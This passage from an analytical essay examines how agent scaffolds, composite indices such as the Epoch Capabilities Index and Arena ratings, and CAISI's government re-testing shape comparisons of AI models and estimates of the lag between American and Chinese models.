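The ranking of two developers' models also reversed between scaffolds. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% in planner-then-executor. In ReAct, Gemini scored about 69% and GPT-5.5 scored at least 76%. With 86 questions, either lead could be due to chance. Still, a tester who used only one of these scaffolds would have named a different winner depending on which one they used.

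Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, contrary to his original plan, so the gaps might differ in normal use. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so contamination could have raised some scores.

### Small samples and scaffolds that do the work

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that the ranking of models on τ-bench also changed with the scaffold. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another.

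Each combination had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so a swing of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chance alone could produce swings of about this size. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, though the direction of its results agrees with the larger studies.

Zhang and colleagues found a more striking effect on ComtradeBench, a test of collecting and cleaning trade records. The benchmark's original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, worked through all the pages and submitted the answer. Its scorer checked only the form of that answer. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. They then had the models do the scaffold's jobs themselves and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Scores for eight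 models ranged from 0 to 0.974. A scaffold that does too much can hide real differences between models, and so can a scorer that checks only form.

### Models trained in one scaffold

Models suit different scaffolds partly because developers train them in particular ones. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this with open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. It compared base models with versions of them that had been trained further on records of coding agents at work. Two of these versions were trained on records collected in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved.

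| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B (trained in OpenHands) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B (trained in OpenHands) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Both trained models did best in OpenHands. The Nebius model fell from 49.7% there to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines of code. SWE-Lego fell to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most attempts contained no usable action. A tester who saw only the score might have concluded that the model could not program.

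Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training makes models depend on a scaffold, because the base models' scores vary less across scaffolds. Those scores do vary less in percentage points, but the difference is less clear in proportion. Before any extra training, Qwen3-32B scored nearly three-quarters lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while SWE-Lego scored less than a third lower. The Nebius model also remained better than its base model in all four scaffolds. Except when SWE-Lego had the formatting problem, the trained models lost only part of the gain from their training.

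The OpenHands scores for the trained models came from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves. Published scores tend to be higher than independent ones, so some of the apparent drop may come from this difference. The experiment shows that a mismatch between training and testing can lower a model's score by many points, but all the models were much smaller than frontier models, so it doesn't show how large the drop would be for a frontier model.

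### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

A clearer example, from September 2026, is a frontier model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it uses few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same unpublished games.

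The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, which gives all models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest parts.

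| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

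The two headline scores use different levels of reasoning effort. The difference between the scaffolds is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 45.1 when both use high effort. Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard scaffold but hardly changed it with the adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than in the Standard scaffold with maximum reasoning, and cost less to run.

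Oddly, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the Standard scaffold. ARC Prize does not explain why. It may be because a model that does not reason privately writes more of its thinking in visible notes, which the Standard scaffold keeps.

OpenAI had already argued that the Standard scaffold understated its models' capability. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported an experiment with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The scaffold then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

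OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the company's main claim. Many reports mixed up the two conditions by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had made this comparison. When both models used the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

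### One scaffold for all, or each developer's best

ARC Prize argues for a common scaffold because differences in scores should reflect differences between models. It also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise uses a fixed scaffold when it compares models.

The objection is that the same scaffold does not affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep it available. The Standard scaffold removed that reasoning, which the model had learned to rely on. A model from another developer might lose less performance, and the gap would look like a difference in ability. The browser results from HAL and SWE-Lego's unreadable tool calls show that this problem occurs in practice.

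Letting each developer use its best scaffold avoids that handicap and tests something closer to what customers use. It also suits tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, because a poor scaffold could make the model look safer than it is. METR chooses a scaffold for each model when it measures the length of tasks that agents can complete.

However, a lead in such a test may come from the scaffold. In Rodionov's experiments on ARC-AGI-3, ordinary engineering raised scores without any change to the model. He ran OpenAI models in a general-purpose agent and changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it had difficulty. A simple script then prompted it to continue. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points.

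Rodionov then had the script, instead of the model, restart a game after a loss. The model already had the information it needed to do this itself. The change closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to a scaffold written specially for ARC-AGI-3. These gains came with higher token use, so some of them may reflect extra computation.

A test that lets each developer use its best scaffold therefore needs a limit on which scaffolds are allowed. OpenAI's two settings are general features that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex, whereas writing a script to manage restarts in one set of games is closer to tailoring the scaffold to the benchmark. One reasonable rule would let developers choose any scaffold if they use it unchanged on every benchmark and publish its cost.

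The two approaches answer different questions:

| | Common scaffold | Each developer's best |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which model does better with the same help? | Which developer's complete system does better? |
| Who needs the answer | Researchers tracking models, and companies that will run any model in a scaffold of their own | Customers buying a finished agent, and officials assessing what a developer's agents can do now |
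| Main risk | The scaffold happens to suit one model | A stronger scaffold passes for a stronger model |

ARC Prize has decided to report both kinds of score, clearly labelled. However, scores from a common scaffold still reflect only that one scaffold, and the Stanford-led results suggest that a second could produce a different ranking.

A more informative design would run every model in every major developer's scaffold. Suppose model A scores 80% in its own scaffold and 60% in B's, while model B scores 75% in its own and 65% in A's. A leads by 5 points when each model uses its own scaffold and by 15 when both use A's, but B leads by 15 when both use B's. Averaged across the two scaffolds, they tie at 70%. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons could not infer the others.

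Such tests are already possible for some commercial scaffolds. Claude Code normally works with Anthropic's models, but Thangarajah and colleagues built software that intercepts its requests and sends them to another model without changing the scaffold. Moonshot's own tests used the same design on a small scale, and Kimi K3 did slightly better in Anthropic's scaffold than in Moonshot's. Features that depend on a developer's own servers are harder to move. For example, a tester cannot transfer OpenAI's stored private reasoning to a rival's model. Testers can only compare complete systems when such features are involved.

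## Indices that combine many tests

Few testers can afford to run every model in every scaffold. An index is cheaper because it combines existing scores, sometimes for models that never took the same test. One method, item response theory (IRT), comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, based on which test-takers solved which tasks, and places both on one scale.

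### Comparing models that share no test

IRT can link two models through a bridge model, a third model that took both of their tests. In this invented case, A took only test X, B took only test Y, and C took both:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | no score |
| B | no score | 60% |
| C (bridge) | 50% | 70% |

A scored ten points more than B. But C did worse on X than on Y, which suggests that X is the harder test and that A's real lead is larger. A common IRT formula gives a figure for it:

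score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. A score of p corresponds to log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal the model's capability minus the test's difficulty if the slope is 1.

On test X, A's log-odds are 0.85 and C's are 0, so A is 0.85 units above C. On test Y, C's log-odds are 0.85 and B's are 0.41, so B is 0.44 units below C. A therefore leads B by 1.29 units. That is an odds ratio of about 3.6, so A would succeed about 78% of the time on a task that B completes half the time.

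Now suppose that C's scaffold failed on some of test Y, and that C would otherwise have scored 80%. With that corrected score, B is 0.98 units below C, and A's lead over B grows to 1.83 units, an odds ratio of about 6.2. One badly run bridge test can therefore change the comparison between A and B even though their own scores stay the same.

Chance adds more error here than in a direct comparison. If each test had 100 tasks, the standard error of A's lead would be about 0.42 units, because four scores contribute to it. If A and B had taken the same test, it would be about 0.30.

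With many bridge models, an error in one matters less. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used IRT to estimate the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every non-agentic benchmark in the analysis, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. This is reassuring about tests that many models have taken, but it is weaker evidence about two benchmarks with only one or two models in common, as is typical of new agentic tests.

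### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. However, Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as the institute's own independent product.

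According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about a model's release date, developer or computing power. It produces a range of plausible values for each model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's capability.

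Benchmarks with steep slopes separate similar models better. The institute illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The index has a substantial but variable amount of agentic content. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 32 outside leaderboards. Roughly a dozen of these test agents, including Terminal-Bench, OSWorld (operating a computer) and the Remote Labor Index (freelance work). Another 14 benchmarks use developer-reported scores, and nearly all of these are older question-answering tests.

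Each model has scores on a different selection of benchmarks, so two models with the same ECI may have scores based on very different amounts of agentic evidence. When scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI for Kimi K3 in July 2026, only two of the eight benchmarks he named, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents, were agentic. The others covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and chess puzzles.

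The ECI may track agentic capability fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted METR's measure of how long a task agents can complete with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. However, the comparison covered models of very different strengths, and most abilities rise together over such a range, so the correlation is weaker evidence about the order of leading models released within weeks of each other. METR's results have since become one of the ECI's inputs, so repeating the test now would be partly circular.

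The ECI also inherits the problems of its sources. Ho and colleagues noted that outside leaderboards generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. The ECI's statistical model has no term for the scaffold, so it attributes the resulting score differences to capability or noise.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses its tests and decides how much each one counts. When Kimi K3 came out, its Intelligence Index was a weighted average with these weights, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June:

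| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work by agents) | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and avoiding false answers) | 12% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% |
| GPQA, AA-LCR and CritPt (science, long texts and physics) | 6% each |

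The first three tests are agentic and make up half the index. Adding SciCode brings the total to 58%, the figure scaling01 gave for agents and short coding problems. He argued that people should not set such weights by hand, and that the index does not account for how difficult and informative each test is. In his view, the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

An index's weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 80 on agentic and coding tests and 50 on everything else, while another scores 60 and 75. If agentic and coding tests carry 58% of the weight, the first model leads by 67.4 to 66.3. If they carry 30%, the second leads by 70.5 to 59.

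Artificial Analysis has changed the weights in its index several times. By September 2026, version 4.3 gave agents 30% of the weight and coding 20%, according to Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0 gave a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists weights for that version that add up to 30% for the two Terminal-Bench tests and AutomationBench-AA. Counting FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, as agentic too would bring the agentic share to 60%. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

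Hand-picked weights help readers compare agents because the agentic share is visible and the same for every model, which is not true of the ECI. Readers can also ignore the total and look at the category they need. In version 4.3, tests with private tasks or answers carried 45% of the weight, which gives some protection against contamination.

### Arena ratings

Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, see the responses of two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

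Kimi K3 led Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, which produces the visible part of a website, soon after its release. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) gives ratings of 1,679 for Kimi K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rating formula, voters would choose Kimi K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cited the front-end result when reporting that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. A 57% preference on one kind of task is too little evidence for that claim.

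Of the three measures, Arena ratings reflect agentic capability the least, and ratings based on conversations reflect almost none of it. Building a web page can take many steps, but a voter mainly judges how the page looks and works in a short trial. Few visitors could judge an agent's repair of a large program, or would wait hours for it to finish. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

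### Turning a gap into months

Policy debates usually describe the gap between countries in months, and there are two ways to define it. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

Suppose the follower is six points behind, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 12. The backward-looking lag is 6/14 of a year, or 5.1 months, and the forward-looking lag is 6/12 of a year, or six months. The first can be estimated from past results, but the second is a forecast.

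Estimating the backward-looking lag still requires a choice of method, because the leader rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score. An adjacent-model estimate uses the leader's models just below and just above that score and counts the months since each came out. A trend-line estimate fits a smooth line to each side's best scores and measures the time between the lines. Trend lines are less affected by the chance timing of releases, but they can hide a sudden advance.

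scaling01 used both methods for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. His preliminary ECI of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines gave longer lags on both indices.

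Epoch AI later published its own score for Kimi K3, an ECI of 157.3 (90% interval 154.7 to 159.7) in its data of 1 September 2026. The model is still between the same two OpenAI models, so the adjacent-model estimate does not change. On the institute's trend line, the frontier reached 157.3 around 10 February, about 5.1 months before Kimi K3 came out.

| Index | Kimi K3's score | Lag by adjacent models | Lag by trend line |
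|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 57 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, July 2026 | 155.5 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's published ECI, September 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 5.1 months |

The trend-line figures are not fully comparable. The first two measure the distance between the American and Chinese trend lines, while the third compares Kimi K3's score with the frontier's trend line. The uncertainty is also larger than it appears in the table. Even if the trend line is exactly right, Kimi K3's 90% interval corresponds to a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months.

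In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi concluded from the preliminary score that the model was exactly on the Chinese trend line and so did not break with earlier progress. The published score is 1.8 points higher, equivalent to nearly seven weeks of progress at the frontier's pace. This weakens the conclusion slightly, although Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together, so the rest of the trend line may have moved too.

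The two indices disagree mainly about when American models passed Kimi K3's level. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed it by March on the ECI, but on the Artificial Analysis index no American model did so until Fable 5 in June. A likely reason is that Kimi K3 is strong at coding and agentic work but weaker at the difficult mathematics that the ECI includes. The shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index may therefore be more accurate for agentic capability. But scaling01 also suggested that the skills Artificial Analysis tests are easy to train for. If so, the shorter lag would make Kimi K3 look closer to the American models than it is.

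His forward-looking estimates are less certain. He projected that in early March 2027 Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview launched, but less than eight months after Kimi K3 was released. The target was also an estimate, because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview and scaling01 had to convert one from Anthropic's own version of the index.

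The long-run projections contradict each other. If the trends on each index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on the ECI.

### Average lags between countries and between open and closed models

Epoch AI also estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4.

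For each day in that period, the institute took the ECI of the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. This gives longer lags than measuring only on release days, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese advance. If each new Chinese model were five months behind at release and a better one came every three months, the daily average would be 6.5 months. Kimi K3's lag of about five months on its release day is therefore weak evidence that the American lead has shrunk.

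Under the one-point rule, a small change in score can also change the lag a lot. In the September data, Kimi K3 is 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the rule would date its level to just before GPT-5.4 Pro's release, 4.4 months before Kimi K3's own release. If Kimi K3 scored a quarter of a point higher, it would count as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro. The relevant date would then be 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead, and the lag would fall to 2.8 months.

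Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models uses a more lenient rule. Epoch AI calculated each model's score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these calculations. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points from January to May 2026.

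Under this rule, noisier scores produce shorter lags, because a weaker model will more often come out ahead by chance. When the institute instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap supports the longer figure, since it equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the averages of four and seven months describe largely the same models. Because the averages use different rules and cover different periods, the difference between them does not show that China closed three months of the gap. Both averages may understate the gap. The institute warns that open-weight developers seem to train more aggressively for public benchmarks, and the index leaves out unreleased models.

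### Percentages and months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena at 2.7%. This sounds much smaller than a lag of seven months, but both can be right. The percentage describes a difference in scores at one moment, while the lag also depends on how fast the leader improves:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points the leader gains per year

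Kimi K3's ECI score shows how the same gap can be expressed as a percentage or as time. When Kimi K3 came out, Fable 5 had the highest score at 162.5, which was 5.2 points, or 3.3%, higher than Kimi K3's. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about 4.4 months to gain 5.2 points.

The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in points stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about six points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, a seven-point gap was a lag of 14 months. At the later rate of 14 points a year, the same gap is a lag of six months.

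Another problem with the percentage is that neither Arena nor the ECI has a meaningful zero. If the leading model on Arena had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of votes. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing the result of any vote. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ratings of this kind have a real meaning as chances of winning but do not measure amounts of ability. The intervals on the ECI also depend on the assumptions of its statistical model. SPAR's percentage gaps between the two countries need the same caution when they come from scales without a true zero.

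### Testing the assumption of a single capability

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out the two assumptions that a simple IRT analysis makes. The first is that a model's results depend mainly on one underlying ability. The second is that, once that ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another.

Agent tests can violate the second assumption. When a scaffold cannot read a model's tool calls, as happened with SWE-Lego in OpenCode, the model fails many tasks for the same reason. Treating those failures as independent overstates the certainty that the model is weak.

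Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the first assumption is false but used it for simplicity. They checked how well a single capability score, together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, could reproduce the actual results. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number accounts for most of the variation between models, but the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

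These errors matter most among the leading models. In the 2025 data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale, and the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year. About four months of progress therefore separated the first from the tenth, and a modest difference in specialisation could change their order.

Specialisation also affects bridge models. If test X in the invented case is mathematics and test Y is agentic work, A's lead of 1.29 units combines A's advantage over C in mathematics with C's advantage over B in agentic work. Another bridge model, as good as C at mathematics but better at agentic work, might score 50% on X and 90% on Y. With that model as the bridge, A's lead over B would be 2.64 units. The two answers would differ even if both bridge tests were run perfectly, because nobody has tested A on agentic work or B on mathematics.

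Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which show some of this specialisation. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. The model does as well in mathematics as a stronger model would be expected to, but worse in other areas. Epoch AI scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they cannot show whether agents are improving faster in software than in mathematics.

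The general ECI has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the institute had to add 34 to build its index for that field. The institute has no separate index for agentic capability. Building one would require results from many models on the same agentic tests, run in comparable scaffolds, and such results are scarce. CAISI avoids part of this problem by fitting its own IRT scale to tests it runs itself.

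## Government re-testing under one set-up

A tester with enough computing power can run every model itself and so avoid the errors that an index inherits from its sources. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute NIST, has done this for a series of Chinese models. Its best-known finding, from May 2026, was that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

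### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI ran it on cloud servers it controlled. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning effort, the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a task) and the option to keep the model's earlier reasoning between steps. OpenAI's experiment on ARC-AGI-3 suggested that keeping earlier reasoning can matter a great deal for agents.

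An open model can also score badly because the tester configured it wrongly. As a check, CAISI ran GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. This shows that the model itself was running properly, but it is little evidence that the agentic tests were set up correctly, because GPQA Diamond requires no tools. If the scaffold had misread V4's tool calls, as OpenCode misread SWE-Lego's, the GPQA score would still have matched.

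For the agentic tests, CAISI put every model in the same scaffold, a ReAct agent that comes with the testing software Inspect. It allowed each attempt one million "weighted tokens" on two of the tests and 500,000 on the third. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. For example, if an attempt writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique input tokens, but sends 20 million input tokens in total, it uses 792,000 weighted tokens (300,000 for output, 92,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input). That is within the larger budget but over the smaller one. The weights roughly follow prices, since developers charge much less for repeated input. A model that reasons at length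 may still run out of tokens on a task it could have finished.

CAISI reported these results, in percent:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
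| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| All | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The cyber and software tests are the agentic ones. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, an agent receives a working command-line program and rewrites it in another programming language. The agent's score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and estimated its score for the full set.

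### From nine scores to eight months

The combined score comes from a simpler form of item response theory than the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI fits single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and its formula has no slope:

probability of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

Leaving out the slope treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI gave equal weight to the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The two agentic domains therefore make up 40% of the total, so the result describes general capability more than agentic capability. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, seven more than the table shows.

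CAISI presents the combined scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The ratio looks too large beside the benchmark scores. On PortBench, 78% against 44% is an odds ratio of about 4.5. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If V4 solved three tasks 98%, 50% and 1% of the time, a model with 14 times the odds on each would solve them about 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time. The averages would be 50% and 69%, an odds ratio of 2.2, because the easy and hard tasks leave little room for a difference.

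To convert the score into a time lag, CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, an American model of similar capability that came out eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models and concluded that the American frontier usually leads by about the same amount.

Random variation in the test results adds little uncertainty to this figure. The 95% interval for V4's score is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 was near 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 about eight months later, the frontier gained nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests could change the estimate much more.

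### Why DeepSeek's figures looked better

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI ran its tests. CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores and did not accuse it of reporting false ones. They disagree mainly about which tests to use. V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek left out of its report, especially ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking puzzles.

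CAISI illustrated this with two charts, one showing the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and the other showing benchmarks from CAISI's own suite on which V4 lagged. The second chart is also selective, so together they make the contrast look sharper than it is across all nine benchmarks. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem because it uses the whole suite.

On that suite, V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. Those four were all in mathematics and science, and V4 led by one to five points. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. Overall, Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of solving a given task. A buyer could reasonably side with DeepSeek when looking for help with mathematics, but would have better reason to side with CAISI when choosing an agent.

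The match with GPT-5 is less obvious. Four of the nine benchmarks also appear in CAISI's results for GPT-5 from December 2025, and V4 scored higher on all of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

CAISI may have changed its scaffold or budgets between the two evaluations, which would affect the coding result most. But if the scores are roughly comparable, CAISI must have placed V4 near GPT-5 because of other tests, probably the cyber ones and PortBench. The lag would then be shorter than eight months in mathematics, science and fixing known bugs, and longer in some other kinds of agentic work.

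### Whether DeepSeek tuned V4 to public tests

V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is held out. It is tempting to conclude that DeepSeek trained V4 to do well on famous public tests. American models offer a way to check this, because CAISI later published scores for more of them:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Drop in points |
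|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, shows almost the same pattern as V4, though V4 did slightly better on both the public and held-out tests. If DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests much more than OpenAI had, V4 should have done worse than GPT-5.4 mini on the held-out test.

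Opus 4.8 also scored much lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. Its odds of solving a task are about 2.4 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified and twice V4's on PortBench, so by this measure moving to private tasks did not widen the gap between the two models. The jump from seven points to 34 depends heavily on the comparison with GPT-5.5, which seems to be unusually good at PortBench. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 on PortBench.

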